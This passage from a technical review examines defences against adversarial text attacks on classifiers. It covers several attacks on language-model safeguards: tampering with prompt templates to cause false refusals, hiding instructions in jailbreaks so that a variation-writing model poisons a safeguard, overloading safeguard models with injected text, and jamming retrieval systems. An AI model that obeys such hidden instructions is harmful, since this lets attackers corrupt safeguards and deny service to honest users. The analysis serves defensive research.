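On news stories, with FGWS as the detector and a threshold of about 0.9, this check raised detection accuracy on the new attack's texts from 34.9% to 82.6%. It also lowered the detection rate for PWWS, an ordinary attack, from 96.8% to 88.9%, so more than three times as many PWWS texts went undetected. Results with the WDR detector were similar, with a slightly smaller gain. The paper did not test the check on short reviews, where the new attack is strongest.

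The check could do much worse against an attacker who knows about it. It clears every text that the classifier is more than 90% confident about, whatever the detector found, so it would pass all the texts from Yoo and colleagues' continued attack, which left the classifier that confident in the wrong label. An attacker who wants to waste moderators' time could instead look for words that trigger the detector and keep the classifier's confidence just below 90%. In two of the five examples that the paper prints, the confidence was already below 90%.

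Retraining the detector helped much less. After WDR trained on texts from the attack, a new round of the attack on one-line reviews still left its accuracy at 12% to 16%, compared with 3% to 11% before retraining. Limiting how many flagged posts one account can add to the moderators' queue might do more, though an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

### Tampering with other people's requests

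An attacker can also add text to what someone else submits. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied this attack on safeguard classifiers in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*. Many programs that send requests to a language model wrap the user's words in a template, a fixed text stored in a settings file. If an attacker adds text to the template, every request from that user includes it, and the safeguard classifier on the server may block them all.

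Zhang and colleagues' white-box search begins with a text that the classifier considers unsafe. It then uses gradients to shorten and reword the text until it no longer looks obviously dangerous but still makes the classifier block a wide range of harmless requests when added to them. Adding about 30 characters of English words made Llama Guard 3, an open safeguard classifier from Meta, block 97.4% of harmless requests. When they also banned a list of toxic words, the added text grew to about 49 characters and the classifier blocked 97.6%.

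The attack worked best on short requests and when the added text came at the end. It was about 20% more successful against Llama Guard 3 than against the first Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have paid little attention to deliberately triggered false alarms.

Black-box attackers did worse, blocking 85.1% of requests on Llama Guard 3, 52.7% on GPT-3.5 and 15.5% on GPT-4o. Additions designed for Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests when Zhang and colleagues tried them on GPT-4o. The GPT models were screening requests through their own safety training, without a separate classifier, and both are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. Two existing defences weakened the white-box attack, but with them the safeguards caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of safe ones.

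To reproduce the 97% figure, an attacker needs the safeguard's parameters, which are public for Llama Guard, and the ability to change the victim's template. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing it through a software flaw, a malicious template offered for download or a compromised part of an AI agent. An attacker who can rewrite a victim's files could also break the program, but this attack produces what look like ordinary refusals, so the victim may blame the service. The attack affects only users whose templates have been changed, and it ends when someone restores the template. The result gives little support to Dong and colleagues' premise, in which the attacker only has to submit inputs.

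*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get other people's requests rejected without breaking into any system. The attacker makes invisible changes to harmless pictures, posts them online and waits for people to use them. Since the attacker can't know what text each person will submit with a picture, the method pushes the picture's internal representation towards those of many different unsafe images. If this signal is strong enough, the safeguard rejects the request regardless of the accompanying text. The attack requires white-box access, and in simulated use it made four safeguard models refuse 78% to 84% of requests.

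A similar attack might work on text, because people also pass on words that others wrote. Email replies often quote the original, so an attacker who emails a company might get the company's reply blocked. This is a conjecture, since Shi and colleagues attacked only images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly without anyone noticing.

Systems that look up documents before answering are also vulnerable. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes "jamming", in which an attacker adds one document to the database to make the system refuse to answer other people's questions. The language model itself refuses, not a separate classifier.

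*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that overloads a safeguard instead of causing false alarms. The safeguard is a language model that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Text hidden in a web page or file imitates the safeguard's own method of analysis, so the safeguard keeps working through it and produces 13 to 63 times as much text as usual. In complete agent systems, delays grew up to 148-fold, and other agents that shared the safeguard also had to wait.

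The operator can cap the length of each check but must then decide what to do when a check hits the cap. If the system allows the action, the attacker has bypassed the safeguard, and if it blocks the action, legitimate users lose the service. Blocking produces something close to the attack Dong and colleagues had in mind, because the attacker has planted only a document of their own and the harm comes from the system's rule of rejecting when in doubt.

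### Teaching a spam filter to block honest mail

Many filters retrain on the messages they receive, so a message can affect other people's mail even after the filter has rejected it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used this to attack SpamBayes, which gives every word a score:

score(*w*) = *N*ₕ × *N*ₛ(*w*) / (*N*ₕ × *N*ₛ(*w*) + *N*ₛ × *N*ₕ(*w*))

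where *N*ₛ and *N*ₕ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and *N*ₛ(*w*) and *N*ₕ(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word *w*. A score near 1 points to spam and a score near 0 to legitimate mail. The filter also pulls the scores of very rare words towards a default value, which the following example ignores.

Suppose the training data hold 5,000 emails of each kind, and a word appears in nine legitimate emails and one spam email. Its score is 0.10. An attacker now sends 101 emails that contain the word, and the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam. The score becomes

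5,000 × 102 / (5,000 × 102 + 5,101 × 9) ≈ 0.92

so a word that pointed to legitimate mail now points strongly to spam. A more common word, found in 180 legitimate emails and 20 spam emails, also starts at 0.10 but rises only to 0.40. The attack therefore has the most effect on words that the filter has seldom seen.

An attacker who doesn't know what the victim's future mail will say can include a very large vocabulary in the attack emails. Nelson and colleagues used 90,000 common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When attack emails containing these words made up 1% of the training data, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues report a similar test with smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, also with 1% attack emails. The table shows how the filter labelled legitimate mail.

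| Words in the attack emails | Legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet vocabulary | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

No attacker could send every possible word, so the last row is a theoretical limit. In the other rows, the attack works even though every email is labelled correctly. The attack emails are spam, and a filter that recognised all of them would still learn the wrong associations from them.

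The attack is easy to spot from the size of its emails. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails in the Usenet version contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A narrower version, aimed at a particular email, is harder to notice. A company competing for a contract could send the customer spam containing words it expects in a rival's bid, such as the names of the rival's staff and products. In a test with 300 such emails and an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in the target email changed its label 60% of the time.

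Nelson and colleagues' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new email before the filter learns from it. The operator trains small filters with and without the email and excludes it from training if it causes many more mistakes on messages with known labels. In both studies, this removed every email from the broad attack. In the tests by Barreno and colleagues, it also discarded about 3% of ordinary emails and made training roughly a hundred times slower. The filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 97% to 95%, while the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%.

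This is also detection followed by rejection, but a false alarm does little harm because the recipient still gets the email and the filter only loses one training example. In terms of Chow's rule, the penalty for rejecting is small, so the operator can accept a fairly imprecise detector.

The defence largely fails against the narrow version of the attack, which targets one future email, because that email may have little in common with the messages used for testing. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, the defence removed only 25% of the attack emails, and the filter still labelled 66% of the targets as spam.

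### Poisoning a safeguard classifier

Safeguard classifiers can have the same weakness if they learn from the attacks they face. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied Rapid Response, a method they say Anthropic uses in its safeguards. When someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to answer a forbidden request, another language model writes variations on it, and the classifier trains on these as examples of unsafe text.

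Huang and colleagues hid instructions in working jailbreaks. The model meant to write variations of them followed the instructions and instead produced harmless questions of a kind the attacker had chosen, so the classifier learned to treat such questions as unsafe. The attacker did not need to control any labels or harmless training data. The attacker had to poison only 1% of the 6,000 training texts, which took 18 submissions because the model writes about three variations on each.

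In these tests, the retrained classifier flagged 98% of harmless questions on professional law and 96% of those on econometrics, but only 47% of those on high school biology. Averaged over the five subjects tested, the rate was 77.8% for the targeted subject and 4.7% for the others. Without poisoning, the rate was close to zero. The attack could also target a format, such as multiple-choice questions, or a name. One version made the classifier flag more than 90% of questions that mentioned ChatGPT.

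An operator could easily miss such an attack. When the attack targeted text in HTML, the classifier flagged all harmless questions in that format, none in plain text and fewer than 2% in each of the other formats tested. If 1% of a service's requests were in HTML and the rest were in plain text, the overall false alarm rate would rise by only about one percentage point, but people who sent HTML could not use the service at all. The operator would have to track rejections by format and subject to notice the problem.

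Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model screened the submitted jailbreaks. It missed about 10% of the poisoned ones, so an attacker would need about 175 submissions instead of 18 to get the same number through. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. In the second, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions wrote the variations, which reduced false alarms on law questions from 98% to zero. However, the hidden instructions followed fixed templates, and Huang and colleagues expect that an attacker who adapts them would do better.

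The experiments used a simulated version of the system, with Llama Guard 4 as the classifier and Google's Gemini models writing the variations. Huang and colleagues informed the organisations they thought might be affected before publishing. Neither they, Nelson and colleagues, nor *RedHerring Attack* report a real attack of this kind. All three show what an attacker could do under stated conditions, so they can't show how often a service that rejects flagged texts would face such an attack.

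Detectors of altered text are less exposed to poisoning than spam filters or safeguard classifiers, because they don't have to learn from incoming texts. Mosca and colleagues, for example, trained WDR on attack samples they generated themselves. An operator who does the same prevents outsiders from adding to the detector's training data, but loses that protection by retraining the detector on texts that users submit.

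## Repairing suspicious text before classifying it

A service that repairs flagged texts can label every text it receives, including those its detector flagged by mistake. Dong and colleagues repair texts with the same methods attackers use. Their algorithm rewords a flagged text many times and checks which label the classifier gives the new versions.

### Why rewording helps

Attackers try many wordings and submit one that the classifier gets wrong. Usually the classifier gets only a small minority of wordings wrong, so if the operator rewords the text without trying to mislead the classifier, it will probably get the new version right. A small change is often enough, because most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the text just past the decision boundary.

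Repairing text should work less well against attackers who keep altering it until the classifier is highly confident in the wrong label, as in the continued attack by Yoo and colleagues. When that confidence is above 90%, similar wordings may well get the wrong label too.

Dong and colleagues checked the idea on two kinds of network older than BERT, the convolutional TextCNN and the recurrent LSTM. They made 100 new versions of each altered text and counted how many got the right label. The share was 85% when they translated the text into another language and back, and 71% to 72% when they replaced up to four words with synonyms. The right label had a majority in all but two tests, though they state that it had one in every test. In those two, which used news stories altered by TextFooler, only 38% and 40% of the versions with random synonyms got the right label.

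### Flag, reword and vote

The algorithm uses the KL test, which compares the outputs of two networks, both to flag incoming texts and to check the reworded versions:

1. If the KL test doesn't flag the text, the service uses its label as usual.
2. If the test flags the text but both networks agree on a label, the algorithm rules that label out, on the assumption that an attack has fooled both.
3. The algorithm makes a reworded version and runs the KL test on it. If the test flags this version too, the algorithm discards it.
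4. If the version passes, both networks agree on its label, which counts as one vote.
5. After each vote, a statistical test decides for each label whether to accept it, reject it or continue. Once a label is accepted, the algorithm returns a version with that label as the repaired text.

Dong and colleagues tried three ways of rewording and illustrate them with the altered review "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile".

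- Random synonyms: the algorithm replaces randomly chosen words with their neighbours in an embedding table. One result was "a charming silly trifles that can bring laughter and another smile".
- Targeted synonyms: it replaces the words that contribute most to the difference between the two networks, so that new versions pass the KL test sooner. This turned "childish trifle" into "childlike trifling".
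- Translation: it translates the text into another language and back. Through Hungarian, the review became "A delightful childish little thing that can bring laughter and smiles".

The translation method uses 25 languages, which gives 25 versions of a text. If more are needed, it translates through two languages in a row, which gives another 25 × 25 = 625. The limit is therefore 650 versions per text, and Dong and colleagues set the same limit for synonyms.

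A repaired text can have the right label and still read badly. One review called a film "silly" and "self-indulgent". After the attack and a repair with targeted synonyms, it described "a silly, sumptuous movies about a silly, indulgent director". A service that only counts opinions can still use this text, because it needs only the label. Wikipedia, one of the platforms Dong and colleagues had in mind, could not reasonably replace a contributor's sentence with one like this.

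### When the vote is settled

Dong and colleagues use a sequential probability ratio test, which weighs the evidence after every vote and stops the voting as soon as there is enough. Collecting a fixed number of votes would waste time on easy texts.

In their example, the test compares two hypotheses about a label: that 95% of the reworded versions get it, and that only 65% do. If *z* of the first *k* votes are for the label, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

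*S* = *z* × ln(0.65/0.95) + (*k* − *z*) × ln(0.35/0.05) ≈ −0.379*z* + 1.946(*k* − *z*)

Each vote for the label lowers *S* by 0.379, and each vote against raises it by 1.946. The test accepts the label when *S* falls to −6.9068 and rejects it when *S* rises to 6.9068. These bounds, ±ln(0.999/0.001), correspond to a 0.1% chance of each kind of error.

Eighteen unanimous votes give *S* = −6.83, just short of the bound, so it takes 19 to settle a label. Each dissenting vote cancels about five supporting ones (1.946/0.379 ≈ 5.1), so the label needs 24 supporting votes with one dissent and 29 with two.

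The evidence therefore moves in a label's favour only if the label's share of the votes, *s*, is above about 84%, the point at which 0.379*s* exceeds 1.946(1 − *s*). A label with 75% of the votes will usually be rejected in the end. This may explain much of translation's advantage, since 85% of translated versions got the right label, compared with 71% to 72% of versions with synonyms. These figures are averages, however, and the share varies from text to text.

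One of their examples shows how long a vote can take. TextBugger changed the headline "US city moves to stop Monkey Parking" to "States city turns to stop Monkey Parking", which changed the label from business to science and technology. The algorithm, using translation, began testing "business" at the 31st attempt, "health" at the 51st and "entertainment" at the 73rd. It rejected the last two after about 275 attempts and accepted "business" only at the 627th, close to the limit of 650.

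The main experiments used looser settings, allowing a 10% chance of each error and comparing shares of 96% and 64%, so six unanimous votes were enough. These error rates describe only how the reworded versions vote, so if nearly all of them get the same wrong label, the test will accept that label. The calculation also assumes independent votes, but translations of one sentence through overlapping sets of languages are not independent.

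### Results on TextCNN and LSTM

The table shows the share of altered texts that got the right label after repair, averaged over both networks and three datasets. SEAs is an attack that itself uses machine translation to paraphrase text. Autocorrect is a public spelling corrector, and the last column gives results for the corrector by Pruthi and colleagues.

| Attack | Random synonyms | Targeted synonyms | Translation | Autocorrect | Pruthi and colleagues |
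|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAs | 41% | 48% | 75% | 6% | 30% |
| TextBugger | 68% | 64% | 84% | 23% | 42% |
| TextFooler | 49% | 51% | 73% | 24% | 34% |
| Average | 53% | 54% | 77% | 18% | 35% |
| Average time per text | 59 s | 1 s | 122 s | – | – |

The paper's abstract rounds the 77% to "about 80%" and adds that a repair can take as little as one second, but those figures come from different methods. Translation repairs 77% and takes about two minutes, while targeted synonyms repair 54% and take one second. The paper repeats the mix-up when it recommends targeted synonyms for online use and gives their repair rate as 77%.

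Most of the repair rates also leave out altered texts that the detector missed. For example, SEAs altered 149 news stories to fool TextCNN, and the detector caught 131 of them (88%). The published repair rate for translation, 70.23%, is 92 out of those 131. Across all altered texts, counting the missed ones as failures lowers translation's repair rate from 77% to about 67%.

The comparison with spelling correctors is not very informative, because they had almost nothing to correct. None of the three attacks is designed to misspell words, since Dong and colleagues used only the version of TextBugger that swaps whole words. Networks retrained on altered texts are a more useful comparison. They labelled 52% of TextBugger's and TextFooler's texts correctly, while translation repaired 78.5%.

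Repair succeeded on 56% of news stories, down from 77%, when the attacker had targeted a third network that was not part of the detector. Dong and colleagues do not say which rewording method they used in this test, so the drop may be partly due to the method.

They also repaired 1,000 falsely flagged news stories for each network. After repair, one network labeled 81% of its stories correctly and the other 85%. This is the best evidence for repairing text instead of rejecting it, since rejection would have turned away all 2,000 stories. But repair may also have changed some correct labels to wrong ones. The networks normally label 87% to 89% of news stories correctly, and there is no figure for how many of these 2,000 had the right label before repair.

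The result is also a little puzzling, because step 2 rules out any label the two networks agree on. That makes sense if an attack has fooled both, but in a false alarm the label they agree on is usually right. Judging by the published rates, the networks agreed in at least about three quarters of the false alarms on news stories. Perhaps no other label won the vote in these cases and the text went through unchanged, or perhaps the experiment skipped step 2.

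### A sampled version of Tramèr's search

Dong and colleagues' algorithm resembles the construction in Tramèr's theorem, which searches all the texts near a rejected one for a text that the detector accepts, but their algorithm tries at most 650 texts. A 20-word text with 10 synonyms per word has about 50 million versions with up to four words changed, so 650 is roughly one in 76,000 of them.

The theorem doesn't require a vote, because if the detector is robust, every accepted text within range has the right label and the search can stop at the first one. For the parking headline, the KL test accepted versions with four different labels, at most one of which can be right. Either some translations were too far from the original, or the KL test isn't robust at that distance. Voting often still finds the right label, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

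A classifier with a repair step in front of it is still a classifier, since it takes in a text and returns a label. If it labelled every text correctly despite any edit up to a certain size, it would be robust to those edits, so repair can't avoid the difficulty of building a robust classifier. Repair can make the problem easier by using more computing time on each text and by drawing on what a translation system or language model has learned about wording.

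### TextShield, RAPID and ATINTER

Later systems replace the long vote with one or a few corrections. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pairs a detector with a corrector that changes only the words most likely to be the attacker's. Both use saliency, which measures how much a small change in a word's embedding affects the classifier's confidence in its predicted label. The attacker's substitutes must have a large effect to change the label, so they tend to have high saliency.

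The detector calculates saliency in four ways, passes each set of values to a small recurrent network and combines the four verdicts. If it flags the text, the corrector picks out each word whose saliency *R* satisfies

*R* > *R*min + β(*R*max − *R*min)

where *R*min and *R*max are the lowest and highest values in the text and β is a setting that worked best at 0.4. It replaces each of these words with its most common synonym. This resembles the FGWS detector, which replaces rare words, but choosing words by saliency was 7 to 11 percentage points more accurate on altered news stories than choosing them by rarity.

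RAPID, which Yang and Li (2023) describe in *The Best Defense is Attack*, repairs a flagged text by attacking it again. It runs the PWWS attack on the text until the label changes, on the theory that new edits will draw the classifier's attention away from the old ones. In their example, an attacker had changed "exploration" to "investigation", and RAPID restored the label by introducing "interesting" elsewhere. RAPID makes three repaired versions of each flagged text and uses the label of the one whose internal features are most similar to those of the other two.

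If there are only two labels and the detector is right that an attack has flipped one, the operator could repair it by switching to the other. RAPID's success rate of 99.99% on flagged Amazon reviews therefore mostly reflects the accuracy of its detector. On datasets with four and ten labels, where the system has to find the right label among several, the rate was 92% to 97%. If the detector flags a correctly labelled text by mistake, the second attack makes the label wrong. Yang and Li report a false alarm rate of about 2%.

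In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) pass every text through a rewriting model instead of using a detector. Their system, ATINTER, uses T5, a text-generating model that they trained to undo TextFooler's edits. They paired each original text with the finished attack and with each intermediate step. They also paired unaltered texts with themselves, so that the model would learn to leave normal texts alone.

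The table shows how accurately BERT classifiers labelled unaltered texts and texts attacked by TextFooler. Each arrow goes from the accuracy without repair to the accuracy with repair. Yang and Li give only one accuracy for unaltered texts.

| System | Texts | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextShield | News stories | 94.6% → 94.0% | 45.5% → 89.5% |
| TextShield | Long film reviews | 92.3% → 88.3% | 28.0% → 86.5% |
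| RAPID | News stories | 94.3% | 50.5% → 92.1% |
| RAPID | One-line film reviews | 91.7% | 16.2% → 89.7% |
| ATINTER | News stories | 94.9% → 94.7% | 18.2% → 73.0% |
| ATINTER | One-line film reviews | 92.4% → 92.0% | 4.8% → 24.0% |

ATINTER looks by far the weakest, but its test was harder. In the TextShield and RAPID tests, the attacks targeted only the classifier, and the researchers then repaired the resulting texts. In the ATINTER tests, TextFooler attacked the classifier and the rewriter together, with no limit on queries, so it could discard any edit that the rewriter undid. Nobody has published the same test for TextShield or RAPID, but their figures would probably be lower under it.

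Larger rewriters protect a classifier much better. Averaged over five attacks on one-line reviews, BERT's accuracy was about 20% with no defence, 22% with a 60-million-parameter T5 rewriter and 46% with a 3-billion-parameter one. A rewriter trained for BERT protected RoBERTa, another classifier, about equally well, which helps operators who can't retrain a rented classifier. Against BAE, the 220-million-parameter rewriter raised accuracy on one-line reviews only from 33.9% to 34.2%. This result counts less against the rewriter because BAE often reverses a text's meaning, so there may be no correct original label to restore.

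### What the detector misses

TextShield and RAPID can repair only the texts they flag. Yang and Li tested RAPID on CLARE, an attack that chooses words with a language model and was not in the detector's training data. The detector caught only 60% to 65% of the altered texts, and accuracy after repair was 52% to 65%. For attacks the detector had trained on, accuracy after repair was about 90% or more in three of the four datasets.

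TextShield has the same weakness. Its detector caught at least 90% of texts with swapped words but only 77% to 82% of those altered by two attacks that restructure sentences. Even after the detector had trained on texts from BERT-Attack, TextShield classified only 63% to 65% of that attack's texts correctly.

An operator can send doubtful cases to people. Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023), in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*, combine a detector and a word replacer with rules for when to call in a security analyst. The analyst also sees which words the system suspected. Against seven attacks, repair raised the median accuracy on altered texts from zero to 93%. An analyst can help when the system can't repair a text, but only if the system has flagged it.

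Rewriting every text removes the need for a detector, but it puts honest texts at risk as well.

### Rewriting by large language models

A large language model can repair text without being trained on attacks. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons step by step before answering, to look for odd characters, unusual synonyms, strange sentence structure and shifts in meaning. The model then wrote a cleaned version of the text and an explanation. The classifier was GPT-3.5, and the attacks came from PromptAttack, which uses a language model to write adversarial texts.

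| Task | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| One-line film reviews | 56.0% | 40.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 21.5% | 18.6% |
| Long film reviews | 38.7% | 30.1% |

The improvement is modest for such a capable model, and Guan and colleagues don't report accuracy on unaltered texts. They used only a sample of one dataset because of time and budget, which suggests that running a reasoning model on every text is slow and expensive. They also don't compare cleaning the text with asking the same model to label it directly.

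Their examples show why cleaning is difficult. One long review praised a film, complained about its ending and concluded "except for that, I hate the movie". The model changed "hate" to "love" because the rest of the review was mostly positive. This may well have restored the original word, but if an honest reviewer wrote "hate", the system reversed that person's opinion. In another example, the model corrected "gurl" to "girl" and labeled the misspelling a likely attempt to get past child safety filters, though an ordinary typo would look the same.

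Paraphrasing is simpler, because the model doesn't have to find the attack. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) concerns attackers who reword a paper's abstract to get a better score from a language model reviewer. Paraphrasing the abstract again before the review removed part of the advantage. In practice, operators usually don't know which passage an attacker has changed, so they would have to paraphrase much more of the paper.

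The rewriter also has to be reliable. When *From Insight to Exploit* used GPT-4o with a paraphrasing prompt recommended in earlier work, the model kept returning a stock sentence about the date of its training data. A new prompt fixed this. In a deployed service, the classifier would have labelled that sentence instead of the user's text, and an operator who looked only at the labels might not have noticed.

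Repair can also happen inside the classifier. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffuseDef, which adds random noise to the numbers that represent a text and then removes the noise in several steps. It repeats this and averages the results before the final layer assigns a label. DiffuseDef doesn't produce reworded text, so it suits a service that needs only the label.

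### Damage to honest texts

A rewriter replaces unusual wording with more probable wording, and honest people write unusual things. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains this with Bayes' rule. Its system, DiffTextPure, randomly changes words in a text and then reconstructs it. An ideal reconstruction follows

*p*(*x* | *z*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × *p*(*z* | *x*)

where *z* is the noisy text and *x* is a possible original. The second factor favours originals that could easily have produced *z*, and the first favours text that is common in general. Strings of odd characters added by an attacker disappear because they are improbable. A reviewer's rare slang is improbable too, so a rewriter of this kind may remove it for the same reason.

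Repair does the most damage when the label depends on the wording itself. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence for detectors of machine-written text. It made five paraphrases of each document and scored those instead of the original. The chance that the detector ranked a random machine-written document above a random human one fell from 95% to 81% on unaltered text, and from 96% to 77% when an attacker had already paraphrased the machine's text. A paraphrase mostly carries the style of the program that wrote it, so it hides the evidence the detector needs. In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) report that paraphrasing every input cut evasion of such detectors to 20%, but an evasion rate doesn't count human texts that the detector mistakes for machine-written ones.

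For reviews and news, the loss on honest text is small, but there is far more honest text. If a share *b* of incoming texts is altered, repair increases the number of correct labels only if

*b* × (gain on altered texts) > (1 − *b*) × (loss on normal texts)

On long film reviews, TextShield raised accuracy by 58.5 percentage points on texts altered by TextFooler and lowered it by 4 points on unaltered ones. In the worked example of 100,000 reviews, 1% of them altered, it would correct the labels of 585 altered reviews but cause 3,960 unaltered ones to be mislabeled. The corrections and new errors would balance if about 6.4% of reviews were altered. On news stories, where TextShield lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by only 0.6 points, they would balance at about 1.3%.

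The same calculation gives 2% for ATINTER on one-line reviews, but this figure is very uncertain because a loss of 0.4 points is only three or four of the 872 test reviews.

An operator may still prefer repair below the break-even point, because an error chosen by an attacker can do more harm than a random one. For TextShield on long reviews in the worked case, the attacker's error would have to do about seven times as much harm to justify repair.

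### Time and overload

Rejecting a flagged text takes almost no time, but repairing it can take much longer. The KL test takes about 10 milliseconds per text on average, and a repair by translation takes 122 seconds, roughly 12,000 times as long. On one machine, the 10,885 flagged reviews in the worked case would take 15 days to repair by translation and three hours with targeted synonyms. Dong and colleagues estimated these times on a graphics card from 2017 and noted that the algorithm could make many versions in parallel.

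Their third premise, that rejection invites denial of service, applies more strongly to their own proposal, because repairing a flagged text takes far more computing time than rejecting it. One machine can repair about 700 texts a day by translation. An attacker could send texts on which the vote never settles, such as reviews that are equally positive and negative, so that the algorithm would use all 650 versions and spend 16 minutes on each text. Honest users whose texts were flagged would have to wait behind them.

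As with overloaded safeguards, a time limit forces the service to either reject the texts that reach it or keep labels that may be wrong.

The later systems are much less exposed to attacks that slow them down. TextShield takes 80 to 90 milliseconds per text, compared with 20 to 30 for BERT alone, and ATINTER takes 95. ATINTER does about the same work whether or not a text looks suspicious, so an attacker gains nothing by triggering a detector. Reasoning models are more exposed, because an attacker can write a text that makes them reason for longer, as *From Shield to Target* showed for safeguards.

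### Attacks on the rewriter

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the rewriter. They expect this to be difficult, since the attacker never sees the rewriter's scores and a small edit often changes its output in unexpected ways. But in their own tests, TextFooler still succeeded on 76% of one-line reviews without those scores, using only the classifier's confidences. It made an average of 137 queries per review instead of 95.

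Rewriters that follow instructions are also vulnerable to instructions in the text they are meant to clean, like those that Huang and colleagues hid in jailbreaks. A reviewer could add an instruction to turn the review into praise.

Repair can also cause a safeguard classifier to miss harmful requests, even if nobody attacks the rewriter. DiffTextPure sometimes reconstructs a harmful request as a harmless one because harmful requests are rare in its training data. This does no harm if the language model answers the reconstructed request. But if the safeguard checks the reconstructed request and the model receives the original, the harmful request gets through.

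## Classifiers that withstand altered text without a detector

An operator can also change the classifier instead of the text, so that it gives an altered text the same label as the original. This leaves no flagged texts to reject, repair or send to a moderator. Honest users may still be worse off, because many of these methods make the classifier less accurate on normal text.

### Training on attacks

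Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training uses the worst allowed version of each text instead:

minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *x*′ in *N*(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′; θ), *y*) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, *L* is the loss, and *N*(*x*) is the set of allowed versions of *x*, such as all those with a few synonyms swapped. The maximisation inside the brackets is an attack, and the minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. Each update changes the classifier, so the attack should run again after every step.

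Running a full attack on every training text is rarely practical. TextFooler needs about 1,100 queries for a long film review, so attacking 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million runs of the classifier. Researchers therefore use substitutes that need less computation. The simplest is to generate altered texts once and add them to the training data. ATFL uses a fast gradient-based attack to make new ones during training. ASCC trains on the worst point in the region spanned by the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. This point need not be the embedding of any real word. Xu developed an attack that replaces only one word per text, and found that training on the texts it produced also helped against other attacks (*Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, 2023).

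*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares several methods on long film reviews. Bouri and Saoud attacked a convolutional and a recurrent network with PWWS, a genetic attack, and PSO, which searches with a swarm of candidate texts. The table shows accuracy, as a range where the three attacks gave different results. The last two rows are methods that limit how far the network's output can move.

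| Training | Convolutional, unaltered | Convolutional, attacked | Recurrent, unaltered | Recurrent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 1–3% | 89.1% | 0–2% |
| ATFL | 85.0% | 64–67% | 85.1% | 72–76% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74–76% | 84.3% | 74–77% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 76% | 77.6% | 68% |
| Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2% | 76–84% | 89.6% | 77–84% |

ATFL and ASCC lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by four to five percentage points and prevented most of the damage from the attacks. Neither had trained on the three attacks in the test, so the benefit carried over to unseen attacks, but all three replace words with similar ones. Success after training on synonym swaps is little evidence that a classifier will withstand misspellings or paraphrases. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which adversarial training worked well against the attack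 used in training and less well against others.

One defense is to train a classifier on several attacks at once. Ahmed and colleagues trained their Bangla classifiers on altered texts from all their attack families, which lowered the success rate of every attack. However, this left no unseen attack to test.

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on altered text without lowering it on normal text. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison of BERT classifiers, FreeLB, which shifts embeddings instead of swapping words, raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 10.3% to 29.0%, and an improved version reached 45.3%. Both versions also raised accuracy on unaltered reviews by about one point.

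### Was the comparison with repair fair?

Dong and colleagues tested repair by translation against retraining, and repair won by 78.5% to 52%. For the retraining, they added 10% of adversarial texts to the training set, half from TextBugger and half from TextFooler. They stopped training once a network was as accurate on normal test texts as before and labelled at least 90% of the altered training texts correctly.

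This is the weakest form of adversarial training, because the altered texts stay the same while the network changes. The networks scored 90% on the training texts but 52% in the test, which suggests that they largely memorised their examples.

In another of their experiments, TextBugger altered texts to fool one network, and a second network of a different design, with no special training, labelled an average of 58% of them correctly. The retrained networks labelled 49% of TextBugger's texts correctly. The samples differ, but an operator could apparently have done at least as well by switching to another ordinary network.

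The figure for repair also drops to roughly 72% if texts that the detector missed count as failures.

Dong and colleagues then ran new TextBugger attacks against the retrained networks. The average success rate fell only from 71.5% to 68.2%, so this kind of retraining does little to stop an attacker who can query the new network. Dong and colleagues compare this with much lower success rates against their own system, but those rates measure how often an attack evades the KL detector, not how often repair finds the right label.

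The experiment shows that retraining once on a fixed set of texts is a poor defence. It doesn't show that repair beats adversarial training in general, and ATFL and ASCC would have been harder to beat. It also leaves out running time, although a retrained network is as fast as the original and repair by translation is slow.

### Bounding the effect of synonyms

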